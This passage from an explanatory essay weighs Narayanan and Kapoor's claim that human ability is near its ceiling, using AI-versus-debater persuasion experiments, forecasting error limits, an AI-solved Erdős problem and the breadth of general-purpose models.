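These results don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, at least as they worded it. Agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice, and people often make small gifts to charity willingly, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed similar donation tests. But the results count against the broader idea that human persuaders are close to the limit, because AI changed opinions about one and a half times as much as the elite debaters did before they were coached.

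Speed seems to explain most of the difference. The AI replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at a human pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

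Narayanan and Kapoor accept that humans are slow but consider speed irrelevant in most areas. Speed does matter in persuasion by text, where more resources can also raise capability without any sign of better judgement. A team of people with prepared answers might have narrowed the gap, since the experiment didn't let anyone paste text.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared for both. An AI that clearly outperforms human persuaders in a single conversation may therefore have much less influence on what people believe in the long run.

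The idea of irreducible error is more convincing for forecasting. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. An ideal forecaster says 70% and a good human forecaster says 60%. A common measure of error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. On average, the ideal forecaster's error is 0.21 and the human's is 0.22. No forecaster with the same information could average less than 0.21, however intelligent.

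Such a small difference can still be valuable. Someone who knew the true chance and could bet at the human's odds would make an average profit of about 17% per bet. The limit also depends on what a forecaster knows. With better polling data, the same result might be 95% certain, and the irreducible error would be much smaller.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language models were still less accurate than "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. The models' rate of improvement suggested they might catch up by about the end of 2026. Matching the superforecasters would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI wouldn't clearly do better than trained people and teams.

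Mathematics is a better place to look for room above human ability, because proofs involve no random events and a computer can check them. In an early example from January 2026, AI systems needed little human help to solve a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and proof-checking software confirmed the answer. One solved problem is weak evidence about the ceiling, since a problem can stay open because few people have tried it. But nothing about mathematics suggests that humans can prove theorems as hard as any intelligence could.

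These results concern single tasks, and the chess program Deep Blue had already shown in 1997 that a machine can beat the best human at one of those. But the winners in the persuasion experiments were general-purpose models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. They can also write programs and answer questions about medicine, which makes them much better evidence of breadth than Deep Blue, which could do neither. However, their developers trained them on an enormous range of human writing, including many arguments, so their success at persuasion doesn't show how well they would cope with a task unlike anything in that training.
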